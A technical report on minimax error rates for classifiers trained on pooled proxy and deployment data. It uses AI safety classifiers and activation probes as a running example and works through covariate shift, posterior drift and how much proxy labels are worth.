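# Minimax rates for classifiers trained on proxy and deployment data: when pooling helps and when it hurts

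## The two-sample classification problem

In statistics and machine learning, transfer learning means training on data from one population to predict well on another. The simplest version has two possible labels and two samples, a large one that was cheap to collect and a small one from the population where the predictions will be used. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, start from the usual reason for this imbalance, which is that labels from the population of interest are harder or costlier to get. Statisticians use minimax theory to work out how much the cheap labels can help at best, under stated assumptions about how the two populations relate.

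AI developers face this problem when they build safety classifiers, models that read a chatbot's conversations and flag the harmful ones. A developer might have 10,000 labelled conversations from pre-deployment evaluations and another 500, read by human reviewers, from real traffic. The classifier has to be accurate on real traffic. The developer could train on the 500 alone, on all 10,500, or on some weighted mixture, and it isn't obvious which is best.

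McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) studied a practical case of this problem in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations, on synthetic conversations written by GPT-4o, then added between 32 and 256 examples from datasets that stood in for deployment. Adding just 32 examples helped noticeably. Training on synthetic and deployment data together also beat training on deployment data alone, by a margin that shrank as the deployment sample grew but persisted at 256 examples. This result is encouraging for pooling, but it covers only one concept and one set of datasets, and it does not provide a way to predict when pooling will work.

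### Measuring error on the traffic

The proxy distribution P generates the evaluation data, and the deployment distribution Q generates the traffic. The papers call them source and target. Each produces pairs (x, y), where x is a conversation coded as d numbers and y is 1 if the conversation is harmful and 0 if not. The developer has n_P = 10,000 independent pairs from P and n_Q = 500 from Q.

The label need not follow from x with certainty. Reviewers disagree, and d numbers never capture everything in a conversation. So the basic objects are two probabilities, which statisticians call regression functions:

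η_P(x) = probability that y = 1 given x, under P

η_Q(x) = probability that y = 1 given x, under Q

If the developer knew η_Q, the best policy would be to flag x when η_Q(x) is at least 1/2 and pass it otherwise. This rule is the Bayes classifier, written f\*_Q, and no classifier has a lower error rate on Q. It still makes mistakes. When η_Q(x) = 0.8, for example, it flags x, but the label is 0 one time in five.

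Since nobody can beat the Bayes classifier, the sensible yardstick is the gap to it. The excess risk of a classifier f is its error rate on Q minus that of f\*_Q. At an input with η_Q(x) = 0.8, flagging is wrong with probability 0.2 and passing is wrong with probability 0.8, so a classifier that passes it pays 0.6 more than it had to. In general the extra cost of a wrong decision at x is |2η_Q(x) − 1|, and adding this up over the traffic gives the formula used by Reeve, Cannings and Samworth (2021), in *Adaptive transfer learning*, and by most of the literature:

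excess risk of f = ∫ |2η_Q(x) − 1| dQ_X(x), over all x where f(x) ≠ f\*_Q(x)

Here Q_X is the distribution of inputs in the traffic. Suppose a classifier decides 5% of conversations differently from the Bayes classifier. If η_Q is 0.8 or 0.2 on all of them, the excess risk is 0.05 × 0.6 = 0.03. If η_Q is 0.55 or 0.45, the excess risk is 0.005, because even the Bayes classifier is wrong on nearly half of those conversations. P does not appear in the formula, so the evaluation data affect the excess risk only through the classifier that the developer trains with them. The formula also weights a missed harm and a false alarm equally, which few safety teams would accept as it stands.

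### How evaluations and traffic can differ

Under **covariate shift** the inputs follow different distributions but η_P = η_Q, so a given conversation has the same chance of the label "harmful" in either sample. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes a case at Google DeepMind involving probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Training on long inputs would have raised training costs more than tenfold, so the team trained on short ones, and existing probe designs then did poorly on the long inputs in production. Whether a prompt asks for help with an attack does not depend on how common prompts of that length are, so covariate shift seems a fair first description.

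Under **posterior drift**, the same input has different label probabilities, η_P(x) ≠ η_Q(x). Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, studied off-the-shelf safety classifiers trained under a different policy from that of the company deploying them. In one test, the deployer's policy counted an assistant's agreement to help with a harmful request as a violation, even if the reply contained nothing explicitly harmful. Two of the three classifiers had learned only from categories of harmful content, so such a reply was safe under their training policy but unsafe under the deployer's. On one dataset, their detection rate for this kind of violation was about twelve percentage points lower than for the kinds they had trained on.

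Posterior drift can occur without a change of policy. *Transfer Learning for Nonparametric Classification* (Cai and Wei, 2019) gives crowd work as its first example, where the public supplies many labels and experts supply a few better ones. The crowd may be less accurate than the experts but still right more than half the time. If η_Q(x) = 0.9 and η_P(x) = 0.6, the correct decision at x is the same under both distributions, but the proxy labels carry a weaker signal. If η_P(x) is instead 0.4, the proxy labels favor the wrong decision, and collecting more of them at x makes that decision look more certain.

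Both kinds of difference can occur together, and they always do under label shift, where the share of harmful conversations changes while harmful and harmless conversations each look the same as before.

### Weighting the two samples

Most training methods minimise an average loss, a penalty for predictions that miss the label. With two samples the developer can minimise

(1 − u) × (average loss on the deployment labels) + u × (average loss on the proxy labels)

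where u, between 0 and 1, is the proxy weight. Setting u = 0 ignores the evaluations and u = 1 ignores the traffic. The default in practice is to put both samples in one file and train on the lot. Chen and Feng (2026), in *Reweighting for Transfer Classification*, call this proportional pooling, since every label then has equal weight and u = n_P/(n_P + n_Q).

In the running example, u is 10,000/10,500, or about 0.95, so the traffic gets under 5% of the weight in the training objective, even though the developer will be judged only on the traffic. At u = 1/2, each deployment label would count as much as twenty proxy labels. Chen and Feng point out that increasing n_P makes the proxy average more precise, whereas increasing u gives that average more weight. Under proportional pooling, u rises with n_P, so a developer who buys more proxy labels also reduces the weight on the traffic, perhaps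 without meaning to. If the proxy labels are misleading, the result can be negative transfer, where the classifier does worse on the traffic than one trained on the 500 deployment labels alone.

### What a minimax rate is

Without assumptions, the number of labels alone cannot guarantee a bound on the excess risk. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) recalls a classical result about learning with no restriction on the correct classifier. For any learning algorithm and any sequence that shrinks to zero, however slowly, some distribution keeps the algorithm's error above that sequence at infinitely many sample sizes. This holds even when the labels contain no noise.

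The theory begins with a class of distributions that satisfy stated conditions. For two samples, this is a class of pairs (P, Q). A method's worst case is the pair in the class on which its expected excess risk is largest. The minimax risk is the smallest worst-case expected excess risk that any method can achieve, and the minimax rate describes how fast it falls as n_P and n_Q grow.

Proving a rate requires an upper bound and a lower bound. The upper bound shows that some method's excess risk stays below a constant times the rate on every pair in the class. The lower bound must hold for every possible method. Hanneke and Kpotufe prove it in the usual way, by constructing a family of pairs that require different classifiers but generate such similar samples that no method can reliably tell the pairs apart. When the two bounds agree up to constants, no algorithm can achieve a better rate for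 that class without a further assumption.

### The benchmark: 500 deployment labels and nothing else

To judge what the 10,000 proxy labels add, we first need to know how well a classifier can do with the 500 deployment labels alone. *Fast learning rates for plug-in classifiers* (Audibert and Tsybakov, 2007) gives the standard answer, under two conditions on η_Q.

The first is smoothness. For some β between 0 and 1 and some constant C,

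|η_Q(x) − η_Q(x′)| ≤ C ‖x − x′‖^β for all x, x′

so similar conversations have similar chances of being harmful. With β = 1 the probability changes at most in proportion to distance, and a smaller β allows sharper changes. (Audibert and Tsybakov also treat β above 1.)

The other is a margin condition, with exponent α ≥ 0:

Q_X(0 < |η_Q(x) − 1/2| ≤ t) ≤ C t^α for all t > 0

The margin condition limits how much traffic is nearly undecidable. When α = 0, it imposes no restriction. When α = 1, halving the width of the doubtful band around 1/2 halves the bound on the traffic inside it. This case arises when η_Q rises steadily through 1/2 as conversations go from harmless to harmful. A larger α means fewer doubtful cases.

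Audibert and Tsybakov also need a strong density assumption. The traffic must occupy a reasonably shaped region and have a density there that is bounded above and stays clear of zero. Under these conditions, and with αβ ≤ d for the lower bound, the minimax rate is

n_Q^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d))

When β = α = 1 and d = 2, the exponent is 2/4, so the rate is n_Q^(−1/2). With 500 labels, the rate is about 0.045, ignoring constants.

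This number can be derived by hand. If the traffic lies in a unit square and each conversation is classified by the majority label among its nearest neighbours, the best number of neighbours is of order n_Q^(2β/(2β+d)), here √500, or about 22. Those 22 lie within roughly 0.21 of the conversation, so by smoothness their average label is off by up to about 0.21. The noise in that average is of the same order, 1/√22 ≈ 0.21. Using fewer neighbours would increase the noise, and using more would increase the distortion. The estimate of η_Q is therefore good to about 0.21, and the classifier errs mostly where η_Q is within 0.21 of 1/2. By the margin condition, that region holds about 0.21 of the traffic, and the excess error per mistake there is about 0.21, which gives a product of 0.045.

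A rough version of the lower bound uses the same quantities. Cut the square into cells of side 0.21, and in about five of them, covering a fifth of the traffic, let η_Q sit 0.21 above or below 1/2. Each cell contains around 22 labels, which is just too few to tell above from below reliably. Any method will get a fair share of these cells wrong, and the bill again comes to the order of 0.045. (The condition αβ ≤ d guarantees that there is room for at least one such cell.)

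The rate is sensitive to all of its inputs. Without the margin condition (α = 0), the 0.045 rises to 0.21. If no traffic has η_Q close to 1/2, Audibert and Tsybakov show that the excess risk falls exponentially in n_Q. They also show that, with β = 1, α cannot exceed 1 if η_Q crosses 1/2 inside the region that the traffic occupies, so α = 1 is the most favourable value for an ordinary boundary with traffic on both sides. The strong density assumption also matters, because real traffic includes rare kinds of conversation. If the density can approach zero, the best exponent drops to β(1+α)/((2+α)β+d), which is 2/5 here and gives 0.083 at 500 labels.

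Dimension matters most. Two of the classifiers that Sandoval and Topcu studied represent each input by 4,096 numbers. With d = 4,096, β = α = 1 and 500 labels, the formula gives 0.997, which is no guarantee. The formula is useful only if the traffic varies in far fewer directions than the representation has coordinates. That can happen, and in the analysis in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift* (Kpotufe and Martinet, 2018), d is in effect the dimension of the set on which the traffic lies, however many coordinates describe it. The running example uses d = 2 to keep the arithmetic simple, not as an estimate for any real system.

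With these values, 10,000 labels from the traffic itself would reduce 0.045 to 0.01. The question is how much of that improvement the developer can get from the 10,000 labels they have, which come from another source.

The original papers use some Greek letters differently from this report. Kpotufe and Martinet write α for smoothness and β for the margin, the reverse of the usage here, and Chen and Feng use α for the weight on the deployment data. The letter γ has at least four meanings across these papers. In this report, each symbol has one meaning throughout.

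### What a rate leaves out

The theorem guarantees an excess risk of some constant times the 0.045 above, so 0.045 is not a forecast that the classifier will make 4.5 percentage points more errors than the best possible one. The constant depends on features of the traffic that nobody has measured. At this exponent, a constant ten times larger raises the guaranteed excess risk as much as having a hundred times fewer labels. Comparisons along a single rate are safer because the constant doesn't affect them. If the rate is n_Q^(−1/2), halving the guaranteed excess risk takes four times the labels.

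A rate also describes the worst case in the class, which changes with the sample size. In the cell construction, the hard pattern has cells of side 0.21 at 500 labels and 0.1 at 10,000, so at each sample size it is just too fine to learn. Bousquet and colleagues object that the distribution of a real data source stays fixed while the learner collects more data. The uniform rate is then only the upper envelope of many learning curves, each of which may fall much faster.

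*A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning* (Hanneke and Moran, 2026) extends this idea to noisy labels. For a finite family of classifiers, the best rate for the excess error over the family's best member is n^(−1/2) if it must hold uniformly over all distributions, but for each fixed distribution the excess error can fall exponentially. The speed of the exponential decline depends on the distribution, so a developer with 500 labels cannot tell whether the fast decline has begun. These results also concern a single sample, with no proxy data.

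The pessimism is perhaps easier to defend for a safety classifier than elsewhere, since some users look for inputs that the classifier gets wrong. But these users change Q itself, and all the rates above are derived for a Q that stays fixed while labels are collected.

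## Covariate shift: deployment inputs that are rare in the proxy data

Under covariate shift, where η_P = η_Q, the developer's remaining problem is that the evaluations may contain few conversations like those users write, which would leave the classifier with few relevant labels to learn from. Kpotufe and Martinet describe this shortage with a single exponent, and their minimax rate converts the 10,000 proxy labels into an equivalent number of deployment labels.

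### The coverage exponent

Let B(x, r) be the ball of all inputs within distance r of a conversation x, with distances scaled so that the whole input space has diameter 1. The ball holds a share Q_X(B(x, r)) of the traffic and a share P_X(B(x, r)) of the evaluations. The pair (P, Q) has coverage exponent κ if, for some constant C between 0 and 1,

P_X(B(x, r)) ≥ C r^κ Q_X(B(x, r)) for all r between 0 and 1 and almost every x in the traffic

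If the inequality holds for one κ, it holds for every larger one, so κ means the smallest value that works. Suppose C = 1 and a ball of radius 0.1 holds 1% of the traffic, or about 5 of the 500 deployment labels. With κ = 0, the ball also holds at least 1% of the evaluations, or 100 labels. With κ = 2, the guarantee drops to one label, and with κ = 4 to a hundredth of a label.

The most studied case is κ = 0, which arises when no kind of conversation is more than M times as common in the traffic as in the evaluations, for some fixed M. κ = 0 alone doesn't mean that the evaluations are good, because C is then 1/M, which is small when M is large. With M = 20, the inequality guarantees only as many proxy labels in each ball as 500 deployment labels would put there.

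In an intermediate case, inputs are numbers between −1 and 1, traffic is spread evenly, and the evaluation density is proportional to |x|^κ, so evaluations are rare near 0. A ball of radius r around 0 holds a share r of the traffic and a share r^(1+κ) of the evaluations. The ratio of the second share to the first is r^κ, so the exponent is κ. If the evaluation density vanishes faster than any power of |x|, the exponent is infinite.

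The exponent can also come from a difference in dimension. If the evaluations fill a region of dimension d_P and the traffic lies on a set of dimension d_Q inside it, a small ball of radius r centered on that set holds a share of order r^(d_P) of the evaluations and r^(d_Q) of the traffic, so κ = d_P − d_Q. Kpotufe and Martinet give the example of a classifier trained on general city images for an application that sees mostly stop signs. The relation isn't symmetric, since training on the stop signs and deploying on the whole city would give κ = ∞.

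κ = ∞ whenever part of the traffic has a neighbourhood with no evaluations in it. κ would be infinite for the Google DeepMind probes trained on short prompts if production prompts were longer than any in the training set and the probes' inputs reflected length. It could also be infinite for evaluations written from a few templates, since they may vary in fewer directions than real conversations do.

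### What 10,000 proxy labels are worth

Keep the smoothness, margin and strong density assumptions from the deployment-only benchmark. (Kpotufe and Martinet use a slightly more general form of the density assumption, which they call the doubling regime.) The minimax rate is then

(n_P^((2β+d)/(2β+d+κ)) + n_Q)^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d))

The outer exponent is the same as before. The bracketed expression is the effective sample size, in which n_P proxy labels count as n_P^((2β+d)/(2β+d+κ)) deployment labels.

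This power comes from balancing noise against distortion in the worst-covered part of the traffic, where a ball of radius r holds about n_Q r^d deployment labels and n_P r^(d+κ) proxy labels. As in the deployment-only benchmark, the noise from averaging k labels matches the distortion, about r^β, when k is about r^(−2β). This happens at r = n_P^(−1/(2β+d+κ)) with proxy labels alone and at r = n_Q^(−1/(2β+d)) with deployment labels alone. Setting the two radii equal and solving for n_Q gives the number of deployment labels that n_P proxy labels can replace.

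In the running example (β = α = 1, d = 2), the power is 4/(4+κ). The table gives the results with constants ignored, and also covers the general regime, where the traffic density may approach zero.

| κ | Worth of 10,000 proxy labels | Rate with 500 deployment labels added | Worth in the general regime | Rate in the general regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.010 | 10,000 | 0.025 |
| 2 | 464 | 0.032 | 720 | 0.058 |
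| 4 | 100 | 0.041 | 167 | 0.074 |
| ∞ | 1 | 0.045 | 1 | 0.083 |

At κ = 0, the 500 deployment labels are almost superfluous, and the developer would need more than 10,000 of them to improve the rate noticeably. At κ = 4, the proxy labels increase the effective sample by only a fifth, and the developer would need 250,000 of them to match the 500 deployment labels.

In the general regime, (2+α)β replaces 2β throughout the formula. The proxy labels are then equivalent to more deployment labels, but each deployment label reduces the error less, and the rate is slower at every κ.

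κ is infinite even if only a tiny part of the traffic is uncovered, which seems excessive. Kpotufe and Martinet therefore also consider traffic in which a share ε violates the inequality. This adds a term to the excess risk of at most ε, or of the order of the deployment-only rate if that is smaller. If 98% of the traffic has κ = 0 and 2% is uncovered, the total is of order 0.01 + 0.02. The method that achieves this uses different neighbourhood sizes for covered and uncovered traffic, so the developer has to know which conversations are uncovered.

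### Why no method can do better

The lower bound extends the earlier cell construction to two samples. The construction divides the input space into cubes of side r and selects m of them, with m of order r^(αβ−d). The core of each selected cube holds a share of the traffic of order r^d, and η there is above or below 1/2 by an amount of order r^β. The core's share of the evaluations is smaller by a factor of r^κ. Kpotufe and Martinet put the cube's remaining evaluations in an outer shell where η is exactly 1/2, so those labels carry no information.

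Each pattern of "above" and "below" across the m cubes defines one pair of distributions (P, Q). P and Q share that pattern, and the learner sees n_P draws from P and n_Q draws from Q.

1. Of the 2^m patterns, keep at least 2^(m/8) that all differ from one another in at least m/8 cubes. Mistaking one of these patterns for another costs an excess risk of order m · r^d · r^β, which is r^(β(1+α)). Only the traffic counts towards this cost.

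2. Measure how easily the samples distinguish two patterns, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are. A label from a core contributes about r^(2β), because η is so close to 1/2 there. The two samples together contribute at most about m · r^(2β+d) · (n_Q + n_P r^κ).

3. Apply Fano's inequality, a result from information theory. If the total divergence is below a small multiple of the logarithm of the number of patterns, which is of order m, then every method has a fixed chance of choosing a classifier far from the right one.

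The condition in step 3 holds as long as r^(2β+d) · (n_Q + n_P r^κ) is small. The largest such r is of order N^(−1/(2β+d)), where N is the effective sample size. Substituting this r into the loss from step 1 gives the rate. In the running example with κ = 2, the cubes have side 0.18 and the loss is 0.18², or 0.032. The fixed chance of failure in the proof is only about 2%, but that is enough to establish a rate.

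The proof also shows that unlabelled traffic can't improve the rate without further assumptions. A developer usually has millions of unlabelled conversations, and with enough of them could learn Q_X almost exactly. But all the pairs in the construction have the same P_X and Q_X and differ only in η, so the bound holds even for a learner who knows both input distributions perfectly. Unlabelled traffic can still show where evaluation data is sparse, and so which conversations to send to reviewers. It could also improve the rate under an assumption that ties η to the distribution of inputs, for example that harmful conversations form their own clusters. Smoothness and the margin condition don't imply such a relationship.

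### Why simple pooling reaches the bound

The matching upper bound comes from the benchmark's nearest-neighbour vote, now taken among the k nearest conversations in the proxy and deployment samples combined.

If this classifier decides wrongly at x, its estimate of η(x) must be off by at least |η(x) − 1/2|, so we only need to bound the noise and distortion in the estimate. The distortion depends on the distance to the k neighbours, which is hard to bound well with two samples. Using the distance to the k-th neighbour in just the proxy data or just the deployment data would lose the benefit of having both.

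Kpotufe and Martinet avoid this by dividing the pooled data into k batches, each with n_P/k proxy labels and n_Q/k deployment labels, and taking the nearest neighbour of x in each batch. The true k nearest neighbours are at least as close on average as these k. A batch has no point within distance t of x with probability

(1 − P_X(B(x, t)))^(n_P/k) · (1 − Q_X(B(x, t)))^(n_Q/k)

and the coverage inequality replaces P_X by C t^κ Q_X in the first factor. Both samples now shorten the distance, each to the extent that it covers x. Choosing k of order N^(2β/(2β+d)) balances noise against distortion, and the margin condition turns an error of size t in η into an excess risk of order t^(1+α).

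In the running example, the best k is about 102 at κ = 0 and 24 at κ = 4, so this version requires κ as an input. An adaptive version picks k separately for each conversation. It starts with a few neighbours and keeps doubling k until a confidence interval for η(x) lies on one side of 1/2, or until the successive intervals stop overlapping, a sign that the neighbours have become too distant. It achieves the same rate up to logarithmic factors without requiring κ, α, β or d. Kpotufe and Martinet combine it with a rule for requesting deployment labels only where they are likely to help.

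Neither version gives the deployment labels extra weight, so the developer's default of training on one merged file is optimal here, even though deployment traffic makes up under 5% of the file. Under covariate shift, a proxy label at x′ is as informative about η(x′) as a deployment label there. Adding proxy data can bring the k nearest neighbours of x closer but cannot push them farther away, and proxy conversations far from x do not affect the vote.

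The argument depends heavily on the assumption that η_P = η_Q. If the two functions can differ by up to ε at each input, Kpotufe and Martinet's bound for the pooled classifier gains a term of order (2ε)^(1+α) that does not shrink as labels are added. With α = 1 and ε = 0.05, this term is of order 0.01, as large as the whole rate at κ = 0.

### When the classifier is too simple

Unlike nearest neighbours, a linear probe can't fit every smooth η. Pooling can hurt such a restricted classifier even when every label is correct.

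Suppose a classifier's only input is how much a conversation discusses explosives (not at all, a little or a lot), and it flags everything above a threshold. Suppose also that conversations that discuss them a little are harmful requests for instructions, while those that discuss them a lot are harmless chemistry coursework. The traffic is 60% "not at all", 30% "a little" and 10% "a lot". The evaluations, which have been filled with hard negatives, are 40%, 20% and 40%, respectively.

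On the traffic, the best threshold flags "a little" and above and is wrong 10% of the time, while flagging nothing is wrong 30% of the time. In the merged file, where evaluations outnumber traffic by twenty to one, that threshold is wrong on about 39% of conversations and flagging nothing is wrong on about 20%. Training on the merged file therefore produces a classifier that flags nothing and makes three times as many errors on the traffic as the best threshold. Training on the 500 deployment labels alone would almost certainly have produced the best threshold. A classifier that could treat the three groups separately would have learned the right decision for each group from either file.

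The usual remedy is importance weighting, which *Minimax Optimal Two-Stage Algorithm for Moment Estimation Under Covariate Shift* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces to a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira. It weights each proxy example by the density of the traffic at x divided by the density of the evaluations at x. In the example, the weights are 1.5, 1.5 and 0.25. The weighted error on the evaluations is then 10% for the first rule and 30% for the second, the same as on the traffic.

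With real conversations, the developer has to estimate the weights, and a few very large ones can dominate the average. Zhang and colleagues cap each weight, which adds some bias but makes the estimate more stable. They study how to estimate averages over the deployment distribution, not how to train classifiers. If the traffic lies on a lower-dimensional set than the evaluations, the density ratio that defines the weights doesn't exist. Kpotufe and Martinet note that estimating the ratio can be much harder than the classification problem, even at κ = 0. Importance weighting therefore makes sense for a simple classifier whose best fit depends on the mix of inputs, but a flexible one with well-chosen neighbourhoods can reach the optimal rate without it.

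### The problem of dimension

The deployment-only rate gave no useful guarantee at the dimension of typical text embeddings (the lists of numbers that language models use to represent text), and adding proxy labels doesn't change that. With d = 100 and κ = 2, the 10,000 proxy labels are worth about 8,400 deployment labels, far more than the 464 at d = 2. But the rate improves only from 0.89 to 0.84, so a large effective sample size is not evidence that the classifier will be accurate.

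If the traffic varies in only a few directions, the deployment labels become much more useful, but the proxy labels can become nearly useless. Suppose the traffic lies on a two-dimensional set while the evaluations spread over 10 dimensions. Then κ = 8, and 10,000 proxy labels are worth about 22 deployment labels. If the evaluations spread over 100 dimensions, the same proxy labels are worth between one and two deployment labels. In this theory, a diverse evaluation set protects against κ = ∞, but diversity in directions in which the traffic doesn't vary leaves fewer labels near any real conversation.

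Real deployment inputs won't lie exactly on a low-dimensional set. *Phase Transition in Nonparametric Minimax Rates for Covariate Shifts on Approximate Manifolds* (Wang, Deb and Mukherjee, 2025) allows them to lie within a distance ρ of a smooth d-dimensional surface, while the proxy data fill D dimensions. Its results are for regression and concern the squared error in estimating a function such as η at a given input. A good estimate of η gives a good classifier, since the excess risk is at most twice the average absolute error in η, but the best rates for regression and classification can differ.

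They find a threshold for ρ at N^(−1/(2β+d)), where N = n_P^((2β+d)/(2β+D)) + n_Q is the same effective sample size as before with κ = D − d. Below the threshold, the rate is the same as if the traffic lay exactly on the surface. With β = 1, d = 2, D = 4 and the developer's two samples, the threshold is about 0.18, which is also the radius of the best neighbourhood. Deviations smaller than the neighbourhood don't matter. Above the threshold, the problem becomes D-dimensional and the squared error falls as

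(n_P + n_Q ρ^(−(D−d)))^(−2β/(2β+D))

Each deployment label then counts as ρ^(−(D−d)) proxy labels, or four if ρ = 0.5.

This result also shows a weakness of κ as a description. For any ρ above zero, the traffic has a bounded density in D dimensions, so κ is strictly 0, with a constant C that shrinks as ρ does. Yet at realistic sample sizes the proxy labels can help as little as they would if κ were D − d. Their usefulness depends on coverage at the scale of the neighbourhoods that the classifier uses, not on the limit as balls shrink to nothing.

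The developer can estimate d without labels. In d dimensions, the number of points within distance r grows like r^d, so doubling the number of neighbours multiplies the distance to the furthest one by about 2^(1/d). A factor of 1.41 suggests two dimensions, and a factor of 1.07 suggests ten. Wang and colleagues use an estimator of this kind to make their method adaptive when ρ is below the threshold.

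### Worst-case coverage and average coverage

The exponent κ depends on the deployment inputs that the proxy data covers worst, however rare those inputs are in deployment. Two recent regression results use an average over all deployment inputs instead, which makes them more favourable to the proxy data.

Zhou and Yang (2025), in *On a synergistic learning phenomenon in nonparametric domain adaptation*, study proxy densities that fall to zero at a power-law rate. Suppose deployment traffic is spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1, the proxy density is proportional to x, and β = 1. Then κ = 1, and under the classification formula 10,000 proxy labels would be worth 1,000 deployment labels. Under Zhou and Yang's rate for average squared error, they are worth the full 10,000, because the estimate is poor near 0 but too little traffic lies there to raise the average much. They also show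 that the two samples together can achieve a faster rate than either could alone, when the deployment sample is smaller than the proxy sample but not too small.

Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, replaces κ with what he calls the transfer function,

T(s) = the average of p(x)^(−s) over the traffic

where p is the density of the proxy data. It is large when much of the traffic falls where proxy data are scarce. The rate depends on the largest s for which T(s) is finite, and on the same quantity computed with the traffic's own density in place of p. Unlike κ, which is infinite whenever inputs are unbounded, these indices can describe inputs with long tails.

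One of his examples has a single input with density 2e^(−2x) in the evaluations and e^(−x) in the traffic, so large values are rarer in the evaluations. With β = 1, the squared error falls as n_P^(−1/2) with proxy labels alone and n_Q^(−2/3) with deployment labels alone. With both, it falls as (n_P n_Q)^(−1/3) when n_Q lies between √n_P and n_P. For the developer's samples, the three values are 0.010, 0.016 and 0.006. The combined estimate relies mainly on the proxy labels for common inputs and on the deployment labels for x above about 3.7, where 2.5% of the traffic lies. Constants and logarithmic factors could easily cancel a gain of this size at these sample sizes. The theory also requires each density to vary by at most a fixed factor within small balls, which rules out Gaussian inputs and densities that vanish at a point.

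Extending this optimism to classifiers is risky. Their excess risk comes mostly from inputs where η is near 1/2, so it matters where the evaluation data are sparse. If they are sparse only among plainly harmless conversations, κ overstates the damage. If the evaluations consist of blatant attacks and ordinary small talk, with little in between, the decision boundary runs through the sparse region and the pessimistic rate applies.

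## Posterior drift that keeps the correct decisions

The coverage exponent κ describes proxy data whose labels follow the right probabilities but whose inputs are sparse near some deployment inputs. Cai and Wei study the reverse problem, in which the proxy inputs cover the deployment inputs well but the proxy labels carry a different amount of information than deployment labels do.

In the crowd-work example, suppose crowd workers supplied the 10,000 proxy labels and experts supplied the 500 deployment labels. If both groups favor the same label for every input, a crowd label is weaker evidence for the same decision, and the minimax rate depends on how much weaker it is.

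### The relative signal exponent

Call |η_Q(x) − 1/2| the deployment signal at x and |η_P(x) − 1/2| the proxy signal. Cai and Wei keep the smoothness and margin conditions on η_Q and add three assumptions:

- The evaluations and the traffic occupy the same region, and both densities stay between two positive constants there. This implies κ = 0.
- η_P and η_Q never lie on opposite sides of 1/2, so (η_P(x) − 1/2)(η_Q(x) − 1/2) ≥ 0 at every x.
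- The proxy signal is at least a constant times a power of the deployment signal: |η_P(x) − 1/2| ≥ C_γ |η_Q(x) − 1/2|^γ.

The power γ is the relative signal exponent. Because signals are below 1, a smaller γ is a stronger guarantee. If C_γ = 1 and a conversation has η_Q = 0.6, then η_P must be at least 0.82 for γ = 0.5, 0.6 for γ = 1, and 0.51 for γ = 2. Cai and Wei do not require η_P to be smooth.

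Label noise leaves γ at 1 if the error rate is the same on every conversation. For example, if crowd workers reverse the expert answer 30% of the time on every conversation, the proxy signal is 0.4 times the deployment signal everywhere, so γ = 1 and C_γ = 0.4. The number of labels needed to detect a signal is proportional to the inverse square of its size, so 10,000 crowd labels are about as informative as 1,600 expert labels, and this ratio stays the same however many labels the developer buys. γ exceeds 1 when the crowd's errors are concentrated on the conversations that experts also find hard, so that crowd workers' answers approach coin flips faster than experts' answers do as conversations get harder.

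γ is below 1 when the proxy labels are the more decisive ones on doubtful cases. This could happen if single reviewers label the traffic in a hurry, while a panel discusses each evaluation until it agrees.

### What the proxy labels are worth

Cai and Wei prove that the minimax rate is

(n_P^((2β+d)/(2γβ+d)) + n_Q)^(−β(1+α)/(2β+d))

The outer exponent is the same as in the deployment-only benchmark. The quantity in brackets is again an effective sample size, and the power on n_P converts proxy labels into deployment labels. With β = α = 1 and d = 2, n_P proxy labels count as about n_P^{2/(1+γ)} deployment labels, ignoring constants.

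| γ | Worth of 10,000 proxy labels | Rate with 500 deployment labels added |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 215,000 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 464 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.041 |

The exponent on n_P comes from comparing neighbourhood sizes, as under covariate shift. In a neighbourhood of radius r, the hardest conversations worth deciding have a deployment signal of about r^β, which equals the noise in the deployment labels when n_Q r^(2β+d) = 1. The proxy signal there is about r^(γβ), so the condition for proxy labels is n_P r^(2γβ+d) = 1. Setting the two radii equal and solving for n_Q gives n_Q = n_P^((2β+d)/(2γβ+d)). The term 2γβ reflects how quickly the proxy signal fades as the classifier makes finer and more doubtful distinctions.

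The lower bound uses the cells from the benchmark. In each cell, η_Q is above or below 1/2 by about r^β, and η_P is on the same side by about r^(γβ). Moving both to the other side of 1/2 in one cell changes the joint distribution of the two samples by an amount of order n_P r^(2γβ+d) + n_Q r^(2β+d). When that sum is below a small constant, no method can reliably tell which side they are on.

The values 464 and 100 also appeared in the table for covariate shift, at κ = 2 and κ = 4, because a weak proxy signal reduces the worth of proxy labels exactly as much as poor coverage with κ = 2β(γ − 1). Cai and Wei conjecture that when both problems are present the power becomes (2β+d)/(2γβ+κ+d), which would make 10,000 proxy labels worth 100 deployment labels at γ = κ = 2. They leave the proof to future work.

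The rate also applies when a developer has no deployment labels. At γ = 2, the 10,000 proxy labels alone give a rate of 0.046, about the same as the 500 deployment labels alone.

### How a proxy label can be worth more than a deployment label

At γ = 0.5, each proxy label is more informative than 21 labels from deployment traffic. This is possible because the classifier only has to learn whether η_Q is above or below 1/2, and a proxy label can be better evidence of that than a deployment label.

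In an example from Chen and Feng, a conversation has η_Q = 0.55 and η_P = 0.80. An even mixture of the two distributions gives it a label probability of 0.675, which raises the signal from 0.05 to 0.175. Proxy labels alone would give a signal of 0.30, six times the deployment signal, so a majority vote would need about one thirty-sixth as many proxy labels as deployment labels to be equally reliable.

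The advantage of proxy labels over deployment labels grows with the number of proxy labels. With 10,000 proxy labels and γ = 0.5, the radius at which signal equals noise is 0.046. A neighbourhood of that size holds about 22 proxy labels, and the signal there is 0.046 for deployment and 0.215 for the proxy. Matching those 22 labels would take about 464 deployment labels in the same neighbourhood, or 215,000 in total, which is more than 20 for each proxy label. With only 100 proxy labels, the radius would be larger and the ratio between the two signals smaller, so each proxy label would be worth about five deployment labels.

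When γ is above 1, by contrast, each proxy label is worth less as more are added. At γ = 2, increasing the number of proxy labels from 10,000 to 100,000 raises their total worth only from 464 to about 2,150, so each label is worth about half as much.

### The weighted nearest-neighbour classifier

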